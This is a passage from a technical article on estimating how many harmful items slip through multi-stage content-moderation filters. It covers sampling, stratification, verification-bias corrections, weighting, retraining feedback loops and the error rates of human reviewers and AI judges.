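So a better pipeline is harder to measure. The last row requires more labels than there are items, because the formula assumes that the population is much larger than the sample. The sample would need to contain 96 misses, but only 40 exist. The usual correction for a population of N items replaces n with n/(1 + n/N), which reduces the last two figures to about 324,000 and 704,000. For the last row, the company would still have to label 71% of everything that both stages passed.

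Showing that recall is high is much easier than estimating the number of misses precisely. After stage 1, a 20% error in the number of misses shifts the recall estimate by about 3 percentage points. After both stages, recall is 96%, and estimating it to within 3 points takes only about 140,000 labels, because even a large relative error in so few misses hardly changes recall. But with that many labels, the company couldn't tell whether there were 10 misses or 70, which matters if each one can do serious harm.

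By the same formula, YouTube would need to label more than 300,000 views in a simple random sample to get a range as narrow as the published 0.08% to 0.09%, even allowing for rounding.

### When the sample contains no misses

With rare violations, a sample of affordable size often contains no misses at all. The estimate is then zero, which nobody should believe, but the sample still sets an upper limit. If the true miss prevalence is p, the chance that n random items include no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

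(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Suppose the company labels 10,000 of the items that both stages passed. It has a 67% chance of finding no misses. If it finds none, the upper limit is 3 misses in 10,000 items, or about 300 among the 997,043 passed items. The company can then conclude only that recall is at least 76%, although the true figure is 96%.

To show that recall is at least 95%, the company would need to label about 59,000 items and find no misses. If the population contains 40 misses, a sample of that size would include none of them only about one time in eleven. A sample with one miss is still useful, but the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

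Meta publishes only an upper limit for its rarest types of violation. Its example is 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. A simple random sample of about 7,500 views with no violations would support that limit, but the true figure could be 0.03% or 0.0001%. Meta warns that such limits can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change, so a lower limit in the next report may only mean that Meta labeled more views.

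### Stratified sampling

Most labels in a simple random sample go to items that are obviously harmless. Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, called strata or bins, and labels more heavily where the labels are most informative. The version that Wei and colleagues recommend works as follows:

1. Run a classifier over every passed item to score how likely it is to be violating.
2. Sort the items by score and cut the list into bins of equal size, for instance eight.
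3. Label a small random pilot sample from each bin, for instance 50 items, to get a rough prevalence for the bin. Add one imaginary violating item and one imaginary acceptable item to each pilot, so that a bin without any finds does not look perfectly clean.
4. Divide the full label budget among the bins in proportion to Nₕσₕ, where Nₕ is the number of items in bin h and σₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) is the standard deviation of its labels. Draw the additional items at random within each bin.
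5. Multiply each bin's measured prevalence by the bin's share of the population and add up the results.

The fourth step assigns more labels to bins that are large or whose items are hard to predict. A bin in which almost everything is acceptable, or almost everything is violating, needs few labels for its size. Suppose the highest-scoring fifth of the items that stage 1 passed contains 160 of the 200 misses. The rule then assigns about half the labels to that fifth, and the total number of labels needed for a 20% error falls from 480,000 to about 310,000.

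A poor classifier makes this less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because the scores only determine how heavily reviewers sample each bin. Reviewers still supply every label, and the last step gives each bin its true weight. If the scores were noise, all bins would have about the same prevalence and the method would do no better than simple random sampling. If the classifier consistently rated insults in some dialect as harmless, those insults would end up in the lowest bin, where reviewers would still find them in proportion to how common they are in that bin.

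This holds only if every item has some chance of selection. A company that skips the lowest bin to save money will never find the misses in it. Items without a score can also drop out of the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest avoids this by giving such items a stand-in score, such as the day's median.

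### A simulation and a test on Reddit

Wei and colleagues tested the method on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which earlier annotators had marked 5.9% as toxic. Their filter, a list of ten keywords, removed about 57,000 comments. Its precision was 58% and its accuracy was nearly 95%, but its recall was only 33%.

Toxic comments made up 4.1% of what the filter passed. Wei and colleagues pretended not to know this and counted how many labels each sampling method needed to estimate it to within 20%, which would put recall between 28.9% and 37.9%:

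| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2,247 |
| Eight bins, scores from a simple word-based model | 1,242 |
| Eight bins, scores from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model | 940 |
| RoBERTa with ideal bins and allocation | 353 |

The best practical design saved 58% of the labels, and even the simple model saved 45%. The design in the last row requires knowing the labels in advance, so it shows only how much room there was for improvement. More bins did not always help, because each bin needs its own pilot and the pilots can use up more labels than the bins save.

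The conditions were favorable because RoBERTa is a much stronger model than a list of ten keywords and could easily detect many of the comments that the filter missed. A company that already uses its best classifier as a filter doesn't have this advantage, because a similar model will probably also give low scores to many of the harmful items that the classifier missed.

Wei and colleagues then estimated the recall of moderation for personal attacks in six subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), using comments from December 2022. They labeled 400 visible comments from each subreddit, 50 in each of eight bins. They had no complete record of what the removed comments said, so they assumed that every one was a personal attack, which makes their recall figures upper bounds.

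| Subreddit | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Recall, at most | Labels for 20% error: random | Labels for 20% error: stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% | 1,401 | 1,033 |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% | 2,142 | 1,425 |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% | 2,455 | 2,078 |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% | 2,567 | 1,488 |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% | 3,556 | 2,477 |
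| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% | 7,591 | 5,027 |

An upper bound is informative when it is low. Moderators of r/politics cannot have removed much more than a tenth of the personal attacks, whatever else they removed. We learn very little from the figure for r/legaladvice, because moderators there also delete many off-topic comments. If only one in ten of their removals was a personal attack, recall was about 34%.

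The 95% ranges in the paper look about four times too narrow. It gives 6.42% to 7.58% for r/politics, but the estimate rests on 28 attacks in 400 comments, which supports a range of roughly 4.5% to 9.5%. By the paper's own calculation, getting within 20% takes 1,033 labels, so 400 labels cannot get within 8%. For r/legaladvice, the reviewers found only six attacks, and the upper bound on recall could be anywhere from 70% to 93%. The corrected ranges still support a large gap between those two subreddits, but they don't support the paper's claim that r/politics conclusively has the most personal attacks, since r/AskReddit is only nine comments behind.

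Stratification reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, less than in the simulation. The classifier had been trained on a different subreddit, r/changemyview, so this is a fairer test of what a company could expect from an imperfect model. An annotator labeled about 600 comments an hour, so even the 5,027 labels for r/legaladvice would take just over eight hours. At the same speed, labeling the 324,000 items that stage 1 passed would take 540 hours.

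### Much rarer violations

The lowest prevalence in the Reddit study was 1.5%, which is 75 times the miss prevalence after stage 1 and almost 400 times that after stage 2. The pilot doesn't work at such low rates. With eight bins and 50 labels in each, a pilot on the items that stage 1 passed would contain 0.08 misses on average, so it would usually find none. All the bins would then look the same, and the company would divide its labels equally among them. Even if the top bin contained 160 of the 200 misses, the pilot would need about 7,800 labels in that bin alone to find ten misses.

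The bins are also too wide. An eighth of the passed items is about 125,000, and a good classifier may concentrate most of the misses in a far smaller group. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring items contain 160 of the 200 misses. The company can label all of them and then needs about 95,000 labels from the rest to estimate the total number of misses to within 20%. That makes 105,000 labels instead of 480,000. If the top 10,000 also contained four fifths of the misses that remain after both stages, estimating that number would take about 484,000 labels instead of 2.4 million. Almost all of those labels would go toward estimating the eight misses among the 987,000 lower-scoring items.

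Dobi and colleagues describe a daily sample at Pinterest that doesn't use bins. Instead, an item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score from the site's safety models. The estimate corrects for this by weighting each item by 1 divided by its selection probability, so an item ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. For three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. This is encouraging because Pinterest also uses these models for enforcement, and they evidently still rank items usefully below the enforcement threshold.

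The weights become a problem when a violating item has a very low score. The sample will seldom include such an item, but when it does, the item's very large weight can push up that day's estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that a few such items can have a disproportionate effect when the underlying rate is very low. Their remedies include taking larger samples and combining several days into a weekly figure.

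Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of the three areas and can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the average rate. It keeps the rates confidential, but a calculation from the published figures suggests that the rarest of the three violations made up at least 0.05% of views. That is more than ten times the prevalence of misses after both stages in the example.

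Samples of this size are affordable because a language model does most of the labeling. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. At that rate, the 484,000 labels in the example would take about half a day. However, at a prevalence of 0.004%, the model's labeling errors could easily outnumber the real misses.

### Sampling at the exit of each stage

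A sample from the end of the pipeline can be used to estimate the total number of misses, but it doesn't show which stage caused them. In the earlier example, when stage 1's recall fell from 80% to 60%, the number of misses at the end of the pipeline rose from 40 to 80. A sample of 10,000 items that passed every stage would contain an average of 0.4 misses before the decline and 0.8 after it, so the company would almost certainly not notice the change.

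If any stage can block an item, stage 2 splits the items leaving stage 1 into two bins, blocked and passed, much as a scoring classifier would. The company can label all 1,158 items that only stage 2 blocked, which gives an exact count of the stage 1 misses among them, 160. To estimate stage 1's total of 200 misses to within 20%, it then needs about 96,000 labels from the finally passed items, about a fifth of what a simple random sample of the items leaving stage 1 would take.

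A company can also use a random sample of items that stage 1 has just let through to estimate stage 2's recall on the violations that stage 1 missed, as long as it records what stage 2 does with each sampled item. For a filter that isn't yet in use, a shadow run on the same sample can estimate the same recall.

Under escalation, items can pass at either stage, and the share of passed items that are misses differs greatly between the two. In the earlier example, stage 1 passes about 989,000 items, including 50 misses, and stage 2 passes about 10,000, including 95 misses. A random sample of 10,000 from all passed items would include only about 100 from stage 2, where most of the misses are. Sampling stage 2's passed items separately would take only about 5,000 labels to estimate their 95 misses to within 20%.

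Sampling at stage 1's exit would take 1.9 million labels to reach the same relative error, but a much smaller sample can detect a serious failure. If stage 1's recall falls from 95% to 60%, its misses rise from 50 to 400, and the average number of misses in a sample of 10,000 cleared items rises from 0.5 to 4. A company that raised an alarm whenever a sample contained three or more misses would detect this decline about 77% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in fewer than 2% of samples while recall was still 95%.

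In an AI assistant, the model can refuse harmful requests that a weak input check missed, so a sample of final answers may show nothing wrong. Sampling the requests that passed the input check would reveal the weakness before the company installs a model that refuses less often.

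## Correcting for checks made mostly on flagged items

Most companies have a large set of labels from reviewers who work through the items a filter flagged and a small set from audits of the items it passed. Error rates calculated from the pooled labels are badly wrong, because flagged items were far more likely to be checked than passed ones. Medical researchers worked out how to correct for this decades ago.

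### Verification bias in medicine

Researchers evaluate a cheap test for a disease by comparing it with a definitive test, which is often invasive. Doctors usually order the definitive test for patients who test positive on the cheap one and send home most of those who test negative. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method to correct the resulting bias, called verification bias. They had also reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, found that 26% had a verification bias that the researchers had not recognized.

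*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applies the correction to a heart scan for coronary artery disease. The definitive test is angiography, an invasive examination of the arteries.

| Scan result | Patients | Had angiography | Disease confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 |

Angiography was done on 30% of the patients with positive scans but only 3.5% of those with negative scans. Of the 200 patients with confirmed disease, 195 had a positive scan, so the uncorrected sensitivity (recall) is 97.5%. Begg and Greenes's method applies the disease rate among patients who had angiography to all patients with the same scan result. Of the 427 patients with positive scans who had angiography, 195 had the disease. If the same proportion holds for all 1,423 patients with positive scans,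 about 650 of them had it. The same calculation gives about 144 of the 1,265 patients with negative scans. Sensitivity therefore falls to 650 in 794, or 82%, and specificity rises from 14% to 59%.

This assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had angiography were as likely to have the disease as those who did not. Doctors may have chosen patients by symptoms that the data set doesn't include. Arifin and Yusof also tried a method that lets the chance of angiography depend on the disease, and estimated sensitivity at 71%.

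### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes a closely related difficulty in machine learning, using bail decisions as an example. Researchers can find out whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge releases them. The judge may also notice things in the courtroom that no data set records, so a released defendant and a jailed one with identical files may still differ in risk.

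Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial way around this, called contraction, which uses the differences between judges. The most lenient judge releases the most defendants, which provides the most outcomes. The model under test picks which of those defendants to jail until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers then compare how often the remaining defendants failed to return with how often the stricter judge's released defendants did. This works only if the judges receive similar cases. A platform could similarly use labels from a broad filter to compare narrower ones, but it would learn nothing about violations the broad filter missed.

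When decisions depend on unrecorded information, the data may only narrow an error rate to a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains point estimates only by assuming that selection depends on recorded information alone and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. A court can hardly release defendants at random to satisfy those conditions, but a platform can easily audit passed posts at random, and it then knows each post's chance of being checked.

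### Weighting each label

Let qᵢ be the chance that item i gets a label. Let oᵢ be 1 if it does get one and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ be 1 if the item violates policy and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of violating items in a group is:

Σ oᵢyᵢ / qᵢ

Because oᵢ is 1 with probability qᵢ, item i contributes qᵢ × yᵢ/qᵢ = yᵢ on average over repeated audits. The sum therefore averages to the true number of violating items. This is inverse probability weighting, the correction Pinterest applies to its daily samples. A checked violating item counts as 100 if it had a 1% chance of being checked, and as one if it was certain to be checked. The estimated miss rate is the weighted number of violating items among those that passed, divided by the weighted number among all items.

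Suppose a filter receives 10,000 items, escalates 1,000 and passes 9,000. Reviewers check every escalated item and a random 1% of the passed ones.

| | Items | Checked | Violating | Weight | Estimated violating | Estimated acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 700 |
| Passed | 9,000 | 90 | 2 | 100 | 200 | 8,800 |

Pooling the labels makes the filter's miss rate look far too low and its false positive rate far too high. The filter missed 2 of the 302 known violations, or 0.7%, but the weighted estimate is 200 in 500, or 40%. It escalated 700 of the 788 checked items that were acceptable, or 89%, but the weighted estimate is 700 in 9,500, or 7%.

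If the company audits all passed items at the same rate, weighting is the same as scaling up a random sample. The general formula becomes useful when the chance of a check varies, for example because the company audits high-scoring posts more often. If nobody recorded the chances, the company can estimate them from the features of checked and unchecked items. This requires the same assumption as the heart-scan correction, that selection depended only on recorded features. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, note that this assumption cannot be tested directly with the available data, and that whether every kind of item had a chance of selection can be tested only partly. A properly run random audit makes the assumption about recorded features true by design.

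The correction fails if the checked passed items come from user reports, since people report posts largely because they think the posts violate policy. Even if the people choosing the 90 passed items had been only twice as likely to pick a violating item as a non-violating one, the true number of misses would be about 100 instead of 200, and the miss rate would be 25%. The company can still use reported posts if it checks all of them, gives each a weight of 1, and uses the random audit to represent only the posts that nobody reported.

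### Two finds and large weights

The 40% estimate rests on two posts. If the audit had found one missed post instead of two, the estimate would be 25%, and if it had found three, 50%. The exact 95% interval for 2 misses in 90 audited items implies about 25 to 700 misses among the 9,000 passed items, so the miss rate could be from 8% to 70%. The company can rule out the pooled figure of 0.7%, but it can't tell whether the filter is good or poor. Estimating the number of misses to within 20% would take about 2,900 audited items, which would narrow the miss rate to between 35% and 44%.

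Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found published medical results that were just as fragile. A study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because none of the patients who tested negative and had the definitive examination turned out to be ill. If one of them had been ill, the figure would have dropped to 70%. A heart-scan study with 32 known misses was much more stable. Its estimated sensitivity would have been 68% with 25 misses and 62% with 40. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the definitive test. The correction was right on average, but a single study measured how well the test separated ill from healthy people only about as precisely as a study of 100 fully checked patients would.

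A few very large weights can also distort an estimate, as Pinterest found with its daily samples. Suppose a company audits only 0.1% of its lowest-scoring posts, and 100 of the posts in that whole group are misses. About nine audits in ten will find none of the misses, so the estimate will leave them all out. Most of the other audits will find one and count it as 1,000.

A common remedy is to clip the weights, which means setting a maximum. With a cap of 100, the rare find counts as 100 instead of 1,000, so the estimate varies less. But the 100 misses now contribute only about 10 to the estimate on average.

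In the example with 9,000 passed items, clipping the weights at 20 would reduce the estimated misses from 200 to 40 and the miss rate from 40% to 12%. An interval calculated from the clipped weights would run from about 2% to 32% and exclude the unclipped estimate of 40%. Clipping also wouldn't make the estimated number of misses more stable relative to its size, because every passed item in the example has the same weight. Whenever all escalated items are reviewed and have a weight of 1, clipping can only lower the estimated miss rate. A company that clips should therefore publish the cap and the unclipped result alongside the clipped one.

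### A test on health records

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) tests the weighted method on algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a particular condition. Reviewers read the chart of every patient the algorithm flags and a random sample of the other charts, as a platform might review every escalated post and audit some of the rest.

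The researchers first simulated 162 scenarios with different disease rates, algorithms and sample sizes, running each 2,000 times. Every simulated group had 3,000 patients, and reviewers checked 150 to 400 of the unflagged ones. On average across the scenarios, ignoring the unequal checking overstated sensitivity by 0.129 and understated specificity by 0.381. A true sensitivity of 0.80 would thus appear to be about 0.93. With weights, the estimated sensitivity was about 0.005 too high and the error in specificity was negligible. The 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time.

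Tang and colleagues then made reviewers slightly more likely to check patients who had the disease, with odds 1.2 times those for other patients in the same risk group. This biased the sensitivity estimates downward, and their intervals contained the true sensitivity less often.

The researchers also used real records from breast cancer patients at Duke University's health system. Reviewers had read all 3,336 charts, so the researchers could compare estimates from many samples with the true value. For recurrence within three years, 2,503 patients had usable records and the algorithm's true sensitivity was 63%. Across 500 samples of 125 unflagged patients each, the weighted estimates averaged 65.5%, but 95% of them fell between 45% and 87%.

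The published figures imply that the algorithm caught 68 recurrences and missed 40, and that a sample of 125 contained, on average, about two of those missed recurrences. Pooling the labels would therefore have given a sensitivity of about 97%. Weighting removes most of that error, but an estimate from a single sample can still be off by more than 20 percentage points.

### PinSieve at Pinterest

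*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that uses these weights. Pinterest looks for one type of low-quality content and settles the easy cases with simple models and rules. The remaining "grey-zone" items go to PinSieve, a small model that reads images and text. It scores each item from 0 to 1 by comparing how strongly it favors "yes" and "no" as the answer. Items below a threshold pass automatically, and the rest go to human reviewers. Pinterest sets the threshold to meet a target miss rate and audits a sample of the automatic passes.

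For each item, the system logs the model version, score, threshold, route and time period. It also logs the label, whether it came from ordinary review or an audit, and the audit probability. Other fields summarize the item's context and help select examples for retraining.

Gao and colleagues estimate the miss rate as:

weighted low-quality items among the automatic passes / weighted low-quality items among all labeled items

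The weights come from the logged audit probabilities. Pinterest clips extreme weights and also calculates unweighted figures as a secondary check. The paper doesn't give the cap, so it is hard to tell how much clipping lowered the estimates.

PinSieve first ran in shadow for three weeks alongside the module it was to replace. This was a good time to look for its misses, because reviewers still saw the items that PinSieve would have passed but the old module escalated. If the two systems passed about the same shares of items then as in the production comparison, these were at least half of the items PinSieve would have passed. After the switch, Pinterest had to rely on audits to label items that PinSieve passed.

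In production, the share of grey-zone items that passed automatically rose from 20.48% to 41.99%, which reduced the share sent to reviewers by about 27%. Review productivity rose by 25.7%, costs fell by 16.2%, and results became available the same day instead of the next.

The estimated miss rate was 13.18%, slightly lower than the old module's. The increase in automatic passes comes from counting the system's own decisions, so there is little reason to doubt it. The small improvement in the miss rate is less certain because it depends on audits and the paper gives no interval for it. Both miss rates cover only the grey zone, so they leave out low-quality items that earlier stages passed.

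The model performed better in offline tests, where the final version passed 46.90% of items with a miss rate of 8.71%. In production it passed fewer items and missed a larger share of the low-quality ones. The tests used different data, so the difference may reflect a change in traffic, but it is still a good reason not to treat an offline figure as a forecast.

### How retraining can entrench a blind spot

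Companies also use review labels to train the next version of a filter, so a blind spot in one version can affect the next. Suppose 200 of the 500 violating posts in the worked example use a new slang term, and no acceptable post uses it. The filter escalates 50 of these 200 posts for other reasons and passes the remaining 150.

If the company treats every unchecked post as acceptable, about three quarters of the posts with the term will have the wrong label. The next version then estimates that such posts have only about a 25% chance of violating policy. If it escalates only posts with an estimated chance of 30% or more, it passes all 200. Reviewers then see none of them outside the audit, and the following training set appears to confirm that the term is harmless. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes the same mistake in medicine, where counting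 untested patients as healthy can amplify bias against groups that doctors test less often.

Training only on reviewed posts works better in this example because all 50 escalated posts with the slang term are labeled correctly. But it can't help with a term that the filter never escalates, since no post containing that term will be in the training data. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes this as the worst case for any system that controls its own training data, because the system never observes the outcome for something it scored low and so never corrects the score. The paper proposes giving every candidate a minimum chance of selection. Choosing at random among the candidates above the cutoff isn't enough, because those below it still have no chance.

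A 1% audit gives each of the 150 passed posts a 1% chance of being checked. The audit has a 78% chance of finding at least one of them in the first month, and each one found can count as 100 examples in training.

People can make the loop worse by changing what they post. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a cycle in which a decision-maker publishes a model, the population responds, and the decision-maker sees labels only for cases that score above a threshold. On a platform, people who learn that a term gets through will probably use it more, which increases the misses among posts that reviewers seldom see.

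Gao and colleagues tested several ways of retraining PinSieve on six months of logged data. Each month, they selected 50,000 examples from the log, retrained the model and tested it on the following month's data. The table shows the average weighted miss rate if the lowest-scoring 30% or 50% of items passed automatically.

| Training method | Miss rate, 30% passed | Miss rate, 50% passed |
|---|---|---|
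| No retraining | 13.00% | 21.69% |
| Representative random examples | 8.59% | 17.73% |
| Controlled mixture | 5.95% | 13.29% |

The controlled mixture combined representative examples, recent examples, and examples the model was unsure about. An automatic check rejected any batch whose share of low-quality items or distribution of scores differed too much from normal traffic, and the system then added more representative examples. These results are offline, and the production gains came from the original model.

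In a separate test on the last month, the researchers selected examples that the model had gotten wrong. Passing the lowest-scoring half of the items then gave a miss rate of 71.92%, compared with 15.56% for random examples. A model that assigned scores at random would have missed about 50%, so the retrained model ranked low-quality items below acceptable ones.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to distorted labels. The worked example shows how that could happen. Its log contains 702 known errors, made up of 700 acceptable items that the filter escalated and two misses. A model trained on those errors would mostly learn that the items it flags are harmless. Training only on errors is risky even with complete labels, because the model got every example wrong, but selective review makes the imbalance much worse.

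### What to log

Pinterest's log is a good starting point. To calculate weighted error rates later and find out where they went wrong, a company should record the following for every decision at every stage:

- an identifier that follows the item through the pipeline, and the content as the stage saw it, or a secure reference to it
- the time, the stage, the model version, the score and the threshold then in force
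- the action taken (pass, block, escalation or fallback) and the decision of any filter running in shadow
- the probability that the item would be chosen for an audit, fixed before the draw and recorded even if the item was not chosen, along with any features that affected it
- whether the item was chosen, and whether the reviewer actually completed the check
- every label, with its date, the policy version, the reviewer or model that assigned it and the reason for the check, such as escalation, audit, user report or appeal

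The audit probability is easy to lose. If a company audits 1% of passed posts on weekdays and 5% at weekends, a violating post found on a Tuesday should count as 100 and one found on a Sunday as 20. Someone who has only the labels can't tell which weight applies. The company might still reconstruct the probabilities from daily counts of passed and audited posts, if it kept them and sampled at random.

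Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being audited, because calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,000 passed items are in a language that none of the auditors read. The company audits 80 of the other 8,000 and finds two violations, for an estimate of 200 misses. The unread items could contain between zero and 1,000 more. Even if the estimate of 200 were exact, the miss rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

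The company could assume that the unread posts violate policy as often as the others, but it can't test that assumption with the labels it has. It could hire someone who reads the language to audit the old posts, if it kept them. If it deleted them, an audit can cover only posts people write from now on.

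## Allowing for reviewer mistakes and misses common to every stage

Sampling and weighting both assume the reviewer's label is correct. But reviewers make mistakes, and when misses are rare, even a tiny error rate can ruin the estimate.

In the million-item example, 40 misses remain among the 997,043 items that both stages pass, a prevalence of 0.004%. Suppose reviewers recognize 90% of violating items and wrongly mark 0.1% of acceptable ones as violating. In a sample of 100,000 passed items, they will on average mark about 100 acceptable items and 3.6 of the 4 real misses as violating. The miss prevalence in the sample will therefore appear to be about 0.10%, roughly 26 times the true figure. The company would estimate recall at 48% when it is actually 96%.

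The bias changes direction as violations become more common, because missed violations then outnumber false alarms. With the reviewers in this example, the two kinds of mistake cancel at a prevalence of about 1%. The measured figure is too high below that prevalence and too low above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the crossover point for language models that grade answers.

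### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the company knows how often its reviewers are wrong, it can work backwards to the true prevalence. Let p be the true prevalence, s the share of violating items that reviewers mark as violating, and e the share of acceptable items that they wrongly mark. The share of all sampled items that they mark is then:

a = sp + e(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

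p = (a − e) / (s − e)

In the example, a is 0.1036%, so p is (0.1036% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), which is 0.004%, the right answer.

The correction is reliable only if the company knows e almost exactly. Suppose it measures e by giving reviewers 10,000 items it knows are acceptable. They should wrongly mark about 10. If they happen to mark 9, the corrected prevalence is 0.015%, almost four times too high. If they mark 11, it is −0.007%, which is impossible.

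Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate. With n items in the audit sample, m₀ known acceptable items and m₁ known violating ones, it is approximately:

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)²e(1 − e)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − e)²

When p is tiny, the last term in the brackets almost disappears but the middle one does not. Estimating a prevalence of 0.004% to within 20% would take about 74 million items known to be acceptable, even if the company knew a and s exactly. For a prevalence of 1%, about 1,200 would be enough.

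The correction also becomes unstable when s − e is small, meaning that reviewers are little better than guessing. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance grows with 1/(s − e)², so it is nine times as large when s − e is 0.3 as when it is 0.9. Fiedler also cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that the corrected figure can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend titles missing from a catalog, gives a real example. For one film data set, one of the AI grader's error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures came out below zero.

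Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction when e reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example, e is 97% of the measured prevalence, so the correction would apply under their rule, but it would be far too noisy to use. The company has to reduce the number of wrong marks instead.

Using error rates measured in another setting is also risky. In Fiedler's test, one AI grader's s − e was 0.53 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.18 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models in biology made the better model look worse. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI agents and recommends reporting a range wherever the calibration data do not cover the system under test. A new filter changes the mix of items that pass, so a company should remeasure its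 reviewers' error rates after each major change. Pinterest does this continuously by sending a random part of each daily sample to human validators.

### Second review of positives

A remedy that takes much less work is to have an expert check every item that the first reviewers marked. In the sample of 100,000, the expert would check only about 104 items. If the expert's mistakes were equally rare and independent of the first reviewers', the expert would reject nearly all of the 100 wrong marks and confirm about 3.2 of the 3.6 real misses. The estimate would then be about 17% too low, instead of 26 times too high.

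Assuming that reviewers make mistakes independently is optimistic here, because an item that misled one reviewer is probably hard to judge. Dobi and colleagues report that the items Pinterest's AI labeler wrongly marks are rarely harmless and usually lie close to the policy line. If the expert confirms 10 of the 100 wrong marks, the estimate is still more than three times too high. The expert has to reject about 97 of the 100 to leave fewer wrong marks than real misses.

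As with escalation between filters, a second reviewer sees only the items that the first reviewer marked, so second review cannot recover violations the first reviewer missed. Having three people review every item and taking the majority vote can reduce both missed violations and false flags, but it triples the labeling work.

### AI judges as labelers

Language models used as labelers, often called AI judges, have made repeated labeling affordable. Pinterest tests its judges on a "golden set" of items labeled by its policy experts, which Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, use as the standard for human reviewers as well. Dobi and colleagues published results for two policy areas, as differences in percentage points from a single trained reviewer who was not an expert:

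| Labeler | Area A: recall | Area A: wrong marks | Area B: recall | Area B: wrong marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three AI labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Of the three single models here, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1 score in both areas. It also produced the most false positives, so it is the worst of the three for measuring how common a rare violation is. Missing an extra tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by about a tenth, but a few extra false positives per thousand items can make it several times higher.

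The table also gives a lower bound on the human error rate. In area A, some labelers' rate of wrong marks was 2.7 percentage points lower than the single reviewer's, so that reviewer wrongly marked at least 2.7% of the acceptable items. The golden set probably contains more borderline cases than ordinary traffic, but the 0.1% error rate in the worked example still looks too low.

An AI judge can also miss problems because of the form it fills in. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the built-in judge and automatic pass/fail check of a company's food-ordering assistant with a full human review of test conversations. In one batch, the automatic check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. In another batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the check marked none of the conversations as failed.

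The judge had in fact written 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts in a set of 220 conversations, but its form had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalization. It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, and the pass/fail check did not use those scores anyway. The Rogan-Gladen correction fails when the check never flags anything, because a, s and e are then all zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

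Adding judges helps less than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. If the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ, k judges are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

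Kohli deliberately included many questions that people disagree on, so the judges would probably make fewer errors on clear-cut policy violations. Still, their errors overlap enough that unanimous AI labels can't be assumed to be correct. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

### Estimating errors without a trusted answer

When a company has several imperfect labels for each item but no expert label, it can fit a latent class model. The model treats each item's true status as hidden and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often the labelers agree.

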